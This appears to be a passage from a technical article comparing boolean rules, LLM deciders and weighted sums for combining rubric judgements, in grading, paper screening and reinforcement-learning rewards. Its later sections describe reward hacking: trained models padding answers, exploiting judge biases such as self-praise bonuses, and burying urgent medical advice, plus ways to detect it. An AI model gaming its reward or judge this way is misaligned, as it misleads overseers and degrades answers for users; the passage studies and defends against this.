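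If the accuracies are right, the map was 2.9 points more accurate overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two gave different labels in 12.4% of cases, so the model corrected the map in at most 4.8% of cases and replaced a correct label with a wrong one in at least 2.9%. On balance, its departures from the map therefore did more harm than good, as did those of the clinicians in the research that Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed.

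Models still often disagree with experts, whichever method a developer chooses. Even with the map, the best model disagreed with the experts on 29% of domain labels, ten times the difference the map made. Some of those disagreements may have arisen because the experts overrode the map, but many must come from wrong answers to the signalling questions.

### Agreeing for the same reasons

Huang and colleagues also used the older version of the tool, which has no signalling questions and no map. Assessors had to quote the passage behind each judgement, so the researchers could check whether a model relied on the same evidence. They used design C, giving the models part of each trial report and asking for the relevant sentences and a risk label.

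Even when a model picked the same sentences as the experts, it gave a different label from the experts in 19% to 40% of cases. In a test of one model, accuracy was 61.4% with only the experts' sentences and 64.2% with the longer extract, perhaps because the sentences alone left out context that the experts had.

The researchers also report that between 32% and 48% of the models' labels were "blind guesses", meaning that the label was right but the model's sentences didn't match the experts'. These rates are high partly because the sentences had to overlap almost completely to count as a match. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 3.1% under the loosest threshold the researchers tried and 46.5% under the strictest.

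The paper's example shows why a mismatch between the model's evidence and the experts' can be harmless. The question was whether missing data had biased a trial of treatments for a skin disease. The experts quoted a sentence about how many patients the trial planned to recruit. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked two sentences about the analysis, one of which explains how the researchers filled in missing data. The experts and the model both judged the risk of bias to be low, and the model's evidence seems at least as relevant as the experts'.

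### Matching patients to trials

Clinical trials also have an official rule for eligibility, which is that a patient must meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. Jin and colleagues, who built TrialGPT, compared design B with simple percentages rather than with this rule, and the language model did better.

In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, which mostly compares A with C, the official logic did slightly better. The two results are compatible, because a language model may well combine labels better than a crude percentage but worse than the rule that defines eligibility. Neither study tested all three methods.

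### Screening papers for a review

Huotala and colleagues compared a boolean formula with the models' own decisions on 1,726 software engineering papers from 24 published reviews. The expert label is whether the reviewers kept the paper after reading its title and abstract. In the original version, each model judged the paper against the criteria and gave an overall decision in the same output, a setup that again falls between B and C. In the new version, which also had a rewritten prompt, the model judged only the criteria, and code applied the review's formula.

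| Model | Recall, own decision | Recall, formula | Precision, own decision | Precision, formula | Relevant papers missed, own decision | Relevant papers missed, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 213 | 232 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 221 | 235 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 209 | 205 |
| Average of eight models | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 212 | 222 |

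Recall is the share of relevant papers that a model keeps, and precision is the share of kept papers that are relevant. A stricter method normally loses some recall and gains some precision. Here both averages fell, so the formula rejected more relevant papers without getting better at rejecting irrelevant ones. This is the expected result of combining unreliable answers with AND.

Huotala and colleagues advise against the formula because a reviewer who reads the full text will catch an irrelevant paper but will never see a relevant one that the model has rejected. This is a sound argument against this particular formula but a weaker one against design A, since code could just as easily keep any paper that fails only one criterion. The researchers themselves list this flexibility as an advantage of combining the answers separately.

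The combiner also mattered less than the model or the review. With the original prompt, GPT-4o missed 128 relevant papers and GLM 5.1 missed 239, a difference about eleven times as large as the average effect of the formula. GPT-4o missed fewer because it accepted papers more readily, which also let in more irrelevant ones. Results varied even more between reviews. Taken together, the 15 models tested with that prompt found 85% of the relevant papers in one review and 9% in another.

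### When the written rule isn't the rule that experts use

The review with 9% shows how an official rule can fail. It was about minimum viable products (MVPs), early versions that a company releases to test an idea. One of its inclusion criteria was that papers "do not mainly comprise software development-related MVPs", and it gave hardware products as an example. The reviewers evidently wanted papers about software, and had listed an exclusion criterion as an inclusion criterion.

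A person who knows the subject can tell what the criterion means despite a slip like this, but a formula can't. If a model answers the question as written, an AND will reject the papers that the reviewers wanted. The eight newer models disagreed on how to read the criterion, with an agreement score of 0.138, where 1 is complete agreement. The score rose to 0.750 when the researchers reworded the criterion and moved it to the exclusion list.

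Other criteria were impossible to check. Several reviews had criteria about the year or place of publication, which a title and abstract rarely mention. A strict formula still requires a yes or no, so if a model treats "I can't tell" as "no", the paper is rejected.

The researchers rewrote the criteria of seven reviews where the models had done badly or disagreed. They removed what a model couldn't check, split up criteria with several parts, spelled out abbreviations and replaced negative wording with positive. With the formula still in place, the models missed an average of 89 of about 107 relevant papers, down from 95. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the most, from 95 to 74. Rewriting didn't always help, and agreement on another criterion in the same review fell from 0.741 to 0.130.

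These are small gains on very poor results, but they are proportionally larger than the effect of the combiner. A team whose boolean rule disagrees with its experts would do better to look first at the wording of the criteria than at the choice between code and a language model. Asking the experts about cases where they disagree with the boolean rule would also help, because their answers may show that they have been applying a different rule.

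### Tasks without an official rule

Many judgements, such as whether an answer is good enough, have no published formula, so a researcher who compares methods also has to decide what counts as correct. In content moderation, for example, PL-Guard let through fewer unsafe replies than a single-pass judge but mishandled harmless requests more often, so the better method depends on which error matters more.

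Zhang's comparison of atomic and holistic judges, published in March 2026, shows how much the definition of a correct answer can matter. The model has to say whether a reference supports a candidate answer fully, partly or not at all, and the four prompts differ in what they tell it to break into separate claims. These are the accuracies on ASQA, where a complete reply has to cover several right answers:

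| What the model breaks into claims | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 81.0% |
| The candidate answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 71.5% |
| The reference answer | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | not tested |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | not tested |

Splitting the candidate into claims did worse than judging it whole because it missed most of the incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of them when it checked the candidate's claims, because every claim in them was correct. It recognised 87% when it checked whether each of the reference's claims appeared in the candidate.

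For all three models, splitting both answers did worse than splitting only the reference. It also used 71% to 74% more tokens than judging the answer whole, while splitting only the reference used 28% to 29% more. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually pay per token.

The result also held with a different prompt. The original instructions for splitting the candidate answer didn't mention completeness, but those for judging it whole did. Zhang tried another splitting prompt that asked for both accuracy and completeness. On a sample of 50 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with it, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the whole-answer prompt.

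Every prompt is a single call, so the study compares four versions of design C, and this result isn't evidence against design A. The prompts also require the verdict before the lists of claims. A model that follows this order chooses its label before writing any claims, so the lists can't inform the label unless the model has reasoned about them beforehand. The instructions clearly changed what the models paid attention to, but the study can't show how well they would have done if they had checked the claims first.

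The study leaves out an obvious version of design A, in which a model lists the reference's claims that are missing from the candidate, and code calls the answer complete only if that list is empty. This rule might do very well on these questions, since the models were good at spotting missing claims.

### A small sample that reverses the order

No experts labelled the answers in Zhang's main test. For ASQA, the "fully supported" answers are exact copies of the reference, and the "partly supported" ones contain the first half of the correct answers, cut off mechanically. A prompt that has the model look for missing pieces of the reference therefore repeats almost exactly the check that produced the labels, so its high score is not surprising.

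To see how much this mattered, Zhang labelled 60 cases by hand, and 51 of the new labels matched the constructed ones. In the other nine cases, all from ASQA, the constructed label was "partly supported", but Zhang judged the answer to be fully supported. One of these answers gave 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US constitution. That date is right, but the reference also includes the date Congress passed the amendment. A strict grader would call the answer incomplete, though many readers would be satisfied with it.

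With Zhang's labels, the order of the methods is reversed:

| What the model breaks into claims | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate answer | 54 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Nothing | 52 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| The reference answer | 50 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 52 of 60 |

Judging the answer whole and splitting the candidate differ by only one or two cases, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the models' verdicts, so the sample can't show that splitting the candidate is better. Slightly more lenient labels for the same cases can change the ranking of methods, as this sample shows.

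Zhang also tested answers written by models, instead of pieces of the reference. Judging the answer whole again agreed with the labels more often than splitting the candidate did. With GPT-4.1, for instance, it agreed in 113 of 200 cases, against 76 for splitting the candidate. Splitting the reference now did badly on the answers labelled as complete, accepting only 16% to 38% of them. But those labels assume that a model's full answer covers everything in the reference, which often isn't true. The "partial" answers were unreliable too, because a quarter of them were the full answer with an extra full stop. Splitting the reference may therefore have been right more often than the labels were.

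This is a reason for the shop to decide what a good reply must contain before comparing methods. C1 and C2 are similar to claims in a reference, because they list what every draft needs, whatever it says. A model that only checked the draft's own statements would approve a polite message with no deadline. But if the shop's best employees would happily send a reply without a citation, a method that requires one will disagree with them, however accurate it is.

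### One criterion per call or several

Designs A and B both depend on the sub-judgements, so it matters whether a model checks criteria more accurately one at a time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026) tests this on research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens, and on records of AI agents working on software, which average about 49,400 tokens and include every command, result and failed attempt. The study covers only answers on single criteria and doesn't combine them, so it doesn't compare designs A, B and C.

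Two groups of people labelled all 2,458 cases independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then settled the disagreements to produce the final labels. Each score below is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the text meets and its accuracy on criteria the text doesn't meet, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Judge | Research reports | Software records |
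|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

On a single, clearly worded criterion, the best models agree with the final labels about as well as people do. This is a favourable test, because the researchers had removed criteria that were ambiguous or a matter of taste. The result still contrasts sharply with the 71% for RoB 2's domain labels, which need several answers and a good deal of medical judgement.

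Six of the models then checked several criteria in one call on a fifth of the cases. With research reports, accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. With software records, all six became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. The evidence for one criterion in such a record may be spread over dozens of steps, and a model checking five has to keep track of the evidence for each.

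This helps explain why Rao and Callison-Burch found a single call slightly more accurate than separate ones. They also used human labels, but the length of the texts may explain the different result. A model can handle a short text and a few questions at once, and reading the criteria together may even help it tell them apart. The shop's short drafts therefore need only one call. Separate calls would be worth the money if the shop wanted to check a whole afternoon of an agent's work on customers' accounts.

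The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the number of criteria, and no single instruction tested brought all the models closer to the human labels. A strict prompt, which accepts a criterion only if the text meets it explicitly and completely, raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on software records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A more flexible prompt, which accepts equivalent wording, lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 8.1 points.

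The models' mistakes differed too. On software records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked a missing step. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more lenient. These tendencies matter more once a rule combines the answers, so a team choosing a model would benefit from labeling a few dozen of its own cases to see which way each model errs before deciding how to combine the answers.

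## When a model is trained on the verdict

A combiner whose verdicts usually match those of experts on ordinary drafts can still be a poor choice for training. In the shop example, the model that writes the drafts has so far received no information about which ones passed. If the shop trains it on the verdicts, the model will learn to write whatever the combiner scores highly, including drafts that the combiner scores highly by mistake.

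The usual method is reinforcement learning, as in Rule-Based Rewards, with the combiner's score as the reward. Most of the studies below use the GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) algorithm, in which the model writes a group of replies to the same request. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

If the combiner wrongly passes one draft in a thousand, the error hardly matters when the combiner is only checking drafts. In training, that draft earns a high reward, so the model becomes more likely to write others like it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

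### Buying back a missed criterion

The most common reward is a weighted sum:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Suppose the shop gives the correct deadline a weight of 3 and adds six easy criteria with a weight of 1 each, such as thanking the customer and linking to the help page. A draft that has the right deadline and meets two of the easy criteria scores 5/9, or 0.56. A draft that has the wrong deadline but meets all six easy criteria scores 6/9, or 0.67, so training favours it.

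The shop could prevent this by giving the deadline a weight above 6, more than all the easy criteria combined. With thirty criteria, the critical ones would need very large weights, and the rest would hardly count.

Differences in difficulty make the problem worse. The expected reward is the same sum with each s replaced by the probability that the model meets the criterion. Thanking the customer every time is easy to learn, but getting the deadline right requires working out which policy applies. Meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the sum however hard it is, so the model can gain reward fastest by learning the easy ones.

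### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with both explicit and implicit aggregation. Each question had its own rubric, written by a language model that had seen a reference answer. Explicit aggregation gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. In implicit aggregation, a judge gave one rating from 1 to 10 in a single pass.

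One of their rubrics shows how other criteria can compensate for a failed essential one. A patient has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The two essential criteria are the right formula and a recommended dose of about 150 units. Three important criteria cover the reason for correcting only part of the deficit, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. The rubric also has one optional criterion and one pitfall, and the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends 500 units but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives the right dose but leaves out the calculation steps, the patient's data and the optional remark scores 0.68.

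Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. The researchers found that fixed weighted sums offer more control and are easier to interpret, but can be brittle and hard to tune. They leave the choice between the two methods to whoever builds the system.

However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, the main medical test, so a model that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly, whether or not they were better, would also have done well on the test. The importance labels also made little difference. In a separate experiment, the trained model scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. The study didn't test an AND rule.

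### Better coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, looks for compensation directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with rubrics of about 30 criteria, then measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the training didn't use, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

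After the model was trained on the weighted sum, its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its replies became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model answered with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. In another case, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call 911.

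Most of the damage came early in training, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps in a repeat run. Two judges working without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a clear preference. Both strongly preferred the trained model on writing tasks, though, so training on a weighted sum doesn't always do harm.

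The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both measures. Its agreement with individual physicians on criteria of this kind was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a reasonable but inexact substitute for a physician.

### The same criteria with other combiners

The researchers then kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. In one version, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it held. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave a single rating, as in implicit aggregation. They also developed ProRubric, in which a language model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care. A reply with that fault loses credit for the group, whatever else it contains.

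| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average reply, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped by AND | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, judged as a whole | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
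| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Every alternative beat the weighted sum on both measures. The alternatives are too close to rank, since ProRubric's appropriateness varied by several points between training runs. When a different judge scored the same replies, the plain AND did slightly better than both ProRubric and the whole-list rating, and the weighted sum was still last.

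Partial credit did as well as all-or-nothing credit within ProRubric's groups, so the study gives no reason to think a strict AND is better. In all the successful versions, the judge considers several criteria together, and no criterion earns points by itself.

The judge applied the AND itself: it was told that every criterion in a group must hold, and it returned one verdict per group. Code then added up the group verdicts by weight. The study therefore compares a sum in code with several ways of having a language model combine criteria. It is good evidence against the sum, but it doesn't test a boolean rule that runs in code.

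None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to 54.1. The researchers attribute this to adding up the groups, which still lets a model make up for one failed group with another and gain by writing more. This can't be the whole explanation, because the single-group version had nothing to add up and did no better.

Other fixes that kept the sum did little for appropriateness. Limiting length made replies 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, along with smaller changes to other weights, left it at 25.3. This was a weak test of weighting, because a reply could still make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting about three ordinary ones.

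A penalty for moving away from the untrained model worked better with ProRubric than with the weighted sum. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum reached 27.9 and 27.7. A stronger penalty left the models trained with either method close to the untrained model, mainly because they learned so little.

Training without a reward did better still on medical questions. The same model, fine-tuned on example answers that were each the best of six by rubric score, scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric for coverage. But it got worse at multiple-choice science questions, while the models trained with rewards improved.

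### How an AND changes the incentive

Suppose a group of three criteria has a third of the total weight, and the model meets them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. In a weighted sum, each criterion has a ninth of the total weight, so raising any of the probabilities by 0.1 adds about 0.011 to the expected reward.

If the criteria are independent and joined by AND, the group's expected contribution is

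1/3 × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Raising the probability of the hard criterion by 0.1 now adds 1/3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.027. Raising that of an easy one by the same amount adds only 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.006. The gain per unit of probability is the group's weight multiplied by the probabilities of the other criteria in the group. Meeting the last missing criterion in a nearly complete group therefore adds a lot, while meeting a single criterion in a failing group adds almost nothing.

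Before training the model, the researchers tested the incentives by editing its answers to 300 medical questions and recording how each reward changed. The table gives the changes in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped by AND | Judged as a whole | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
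| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a model could raise its score by deleting its main advice and adding a medical term. The AND removed the gain from adding terms, but it penalised the loss of the main advice no more than the sum did. The judge that read the whole list took off 4.5 points for the unnecessary test, although no criterion mentioned it. Supporters of an LLM decider hope for this kind of judgement, which a boolean rule over the listed criteria can't make.

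The derivation also predicts that a model trained with an AND will concentrate on nearly complete groups. In ProRubric's training, the model trained with the AND completed those groups more often than the others, but so did the model trained on the weighted sum, so the result doesn't confirm that the AND works the way the formula suggests.

### All-or-nothing rewards

The same formula shows the drawback of an AND. If the model meets each of the three criteria only 20% of the time, raising one probability by 0.1 adds just 0.0013, about an eighth of what the sum would give. A model that rarely meets any of the criteria in a group therefore gets little training signal when it improves on one of them.

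GRPO makes this worse because it learns only from differences within a group of replies. If all eight replies to a request fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that request. Suppose the model meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently, and the reward is 1 if a reply meets all of them and 0 otherwise:

| Criteria joined by AND | Replies that pass | Requests on which all eight replies get the same reward |
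|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 20 | 1% | 91% |

When the researchers put all the criteria into a single ProRubric group, every reply to a request got the same reward for about two thirds of the requests. Coverage was lower than with several groups (33.5 compared with 35.0), as we would expect from a weaker signal. The GEAR experiments suggested that the judge's mistakes are another problem for strict rewards.

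The shop could give partial credit during training, so that the model learns from a draft that meets three of the four requirements. It could still use its strict rule to decide which drafts to send.

### Paying for length

In 2026, the developers of a medical chatbot with 31 billion parameters also compared the weighted sum with a single rating for the whole rubric. They scored the results on two sets of difficult medical conversations, with and without an adjustment for length.

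| Test | Weighted sum | Single rating |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

The model trained on the weighted sum had the higher raw score but the lower score after the adjustment. By the end of training, it met 89.6% of the desirable criteria in its training rubrics, compared with 72.9% for the model trained on the single rating, but its answers were about twice as long. The developers chose the single rating. They suggest that a judge giving one rating stops raising it once extra details no longer change its overall assessment, while a sum increases with every additional criterion met.

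The adjusted scores depend on how heavily length is penalised. On HealthBench Hard, the adjustment subtracts 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, which implies average answers of about 8,700 characters for the sum and 4,400 for the single rating. A penalty of 1.3 points per 1,000 characters would make the two scores equal, and with any larger penalty the single rating scores higher.

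### Rubrics that leave things out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal but attributed it to the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a weighted sum and a fairly accurate judge. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% without it.

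On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics mostly listing what an answer should contain. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things that should be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims are true. Listing the facts a good answer needs is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or long-winded. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things that should be present, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding faults and making true claims. The researchers note that these are correlations.

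Their experiments all used a weighted sum, so they can't separate the effect of a poor rubric from that of compensation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* helps somewhat, because its medical rubrics come from the same collection, RubricHub. It recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 points of appropriateness lost under the sum by changing only the combiner, and 8 points by keeping the sum and adding one criterion, that the reply should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Making both changes recovered about 17 or 18 points, bringing appropriateness to 43.1 for ProRubric and 44.1 for the single rating.

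*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns that the added criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, which makes its benefit look larger than it is. Still, both explanations seem partly right, and the fixes work better together than alone. A strict AND can't make up for a missing criterion, as the cheerful reply about the burned hand showed.

### Judges that a model learns to please

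Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used. They took the criteria that this judge marked as newly met and measured the share that all three leading models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The most common mistake, at 36% of the false credits, was accepting an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. The judges had instructions in the prompt to answer "true" only if every part held. When a language model applies an AND during training, as in ProRubric, the model being trained may therefore learn to meet only some of the conditions. Judging each part separately and combining the results in code would prevent this mistake, but not the others, in which the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied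 or for being on roughly the right topic.

A model can exploit a single-pass judge too, because the judge's rating depends on an overall impression that the model can improve in ways unrelated to the criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. To study the bias, they deliberately introduced one. One judge scored each reply against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the reply had a particular feature, such as self-praise or certain words.

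When trained with four such biases on two tasks, Qwen3-4B learned to collect the bonus in six of the eight combinations. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the model learned to praise its answers, but the answers got worse and its score fell from 42.8 to 36.1.

The model learned to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On an instruction-following task, it began exploiting the bonus for certain words after about 116 steps and the one for self-praise after about 478. The speed seems to depend on how often the rewarded feature already appears in successful answers. The favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, so ordinary training already encouraged them, while self-praise was more common in unsuccessful ones.

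The bonus was artificial and large, so Wang and colleagues' experiment shows what a model does with a biased judge, not how biased real judges are. It also doesn't test whether separate sub-judgements would offer any protection, though they would at least make the problem easier to trace. If the shop's drafts started to praise themselves and C1 began to pass more often, someone could check the deadlines, whereas a single rating that had risen from 6 to 8 wouldn't show what to check.

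### Criteria with unequal influence

Fan and colleagues (November 2026) also show how the unequal influence of equally weighted criteria can mislead training. They write each score as

score = a + Δ × Y + residual

where a is the judge's average score for replies that fail the criterion, Δ (the "reward gain") is the gap between that and its average for replies that meet it, and Y is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The difference in reward between two replies then splits into three parts. The first reflects how many more criteria one reply meets than the other, the second comes from the unequal gaps, and the last is noise.

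Suppose the judge's gap is 0.9 for the deadline and 0.2 each for citation and politeness. Draft P meets the citation and politeness criteria, and draft Q meets only the deadline criterion. With equal weights and no noise, meeting these criteria adds 0.4/3 to P's reward and 0.9/3 to Q's, so Q earns the higher reward even though P meets more criteria. In one of the researchers' tests, the reward ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gaps favoured the better reply, and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

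Fan and colleagues define the better reply as the one that meets more criteria. In this example the shop would prefer Q, because Q has the right deadline. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how closely a reward follows a count of the criteria met, not whether the shop should want a count. The figures also depend on the assumption that meeting some criteria can compensate for missing others.

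Their remedy is to limit extreme scores. For each request, a program divides all the judge's scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer one. They trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks this way, and its score on a separate writing test rose from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 when trained with raw scores and 48.5 with probabilities. These gains are large and held up over three training runs. Limiting how much a single answer can add to the reward seems worthwhile even for a team that keeps the weighted sum, though it doesn't stop several easy criteria from making up for a critical one.

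### Checking with a different judge

The reward keeps rising during reward hacking, so it can't be used to detect the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second judge, which is stronger than the training judge and comes from a different company. Every 20 training steps, both judges grade the model's replies to a separate set of requests. A growing gap between their scores, or a growing share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met, suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge.

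Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely the model would be to write them without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In four training runs, this measure correlated with the three leading models' scores at between 0.91 and 0.97. When the training judge was weak, the measure stopped improving partway through, while the reward kept rising until the end or nearly so.

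The choice of judge also affects the shop's final check on its drafts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* looked at the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected. A judge from the same family as the training judge accepted 27.5% of them for the untrained model's answers, and between 44% and 46% after training on the weighted sum. If the shop trained its model with one judge and used the same judge to answer C1 to C4, its boolean rule would rely on the judge's answers, which the model had learned to influence. A different judge, or a date lookup in code for C1, would make the final check much harder for the model to game.

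## Who can inspect, change and contest the verdict

When the shop blocks a reply, the employee who has to fix it needs to know why. A manager may want to change the policy, and in other settings people affected by a decision may want to challenge it. Both a boolean rule and an LLM decider can leave a written record. The rule's record shows how the answers led to the verdict, but the decider's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

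### What would have changed the verdict

With a rule, code can try all sixteen combinations of answers and find the smallest change that would have let a blocked draft through. For C1 AND C3 AND (C2 OR C4), the results include these:

| Criteria the draft fails | Smallest change that passes it |
|---|---|
| C3 | fix C3 |
| C1 and C3 | fix both |
| C2 and C4 | fix either one |
| C2, C3 and C4 | fix C3 and either C2 or C4 |

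The draft with the order number is in the first row, so an employee knows to check whether it really contains personal data. A draft in the last row would stay blocked even if someone fixed the privacy problem, so an explanation that mentioned only privacy would be true but incomplete.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows that language models can leave out reasons when they explain a rule system's decisions. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the US with assets above $100,000 and a home they could live in. Either fact rules them out. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed its explanation would reduce their assets, reapply and be refused again because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems in the study, at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more separate reasons would stand if the applicant fixed only one of them.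 These figures count every combination of facts equally, so they don't show how often real applicants face the problem.

Arunkumar V scored explanations from 20 models by whether changing the cited facts could reverse the decision. For refusals with several reasons, the five leading models succeeded 92% to 99% of the time, and the eleven smallest 23% to 70%. When a refusal had four or more separate reasons, the leading models' average fell to 84%. The test is generous because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even a change it doesn't suggest. When three small models had to state exactly what to change, following their advice reversed only 17% to 21% of the refusals.

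Models did better when the prompt asked for every rule that applied. The three small models did best, succeeding 95% of the time on average, when they received the full list of reasons, which code had computed from the rules. The shop could therefore have code work out the reasons and use a language model only to phrase them. In computer security, listing every reason can help an attacker probe the rules, but Arunkumar V argues that people who apply for benefits should get the full list.

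In the same study, model judges approved 84% to 89% of explanations when asked whether the stated reasons were correct, and their ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. GPT-6 Luna separated the two almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

### The reasons a decider gives

In those tests a rule had made the decision, so the researcher could compare each explanation with the real reasons. When an LLM decides, there is no such rule, so researchers have to test its explanations indirectly, for example by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the verdict.

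*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models as judges of paired summaries that were paraphrases of each other. The judges first saw false labels stating which summary came from a language model and which from an older method, and then saw the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. The summaries hadn't changed, so their accuracy and fluency can't explain the new verdicts. Telling the judges to consider four named criteria made almost no difference.

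A third procedure worked better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes. Its verdicts changed only 5% to 22% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from ties, because the judge now recognised most equal pairs as equal and so had fewer preferences to reverse. Tapwal and colleagues report no margins of error, but their result supports collecting the sub-judgements, with evidence, before asking for a verdict.

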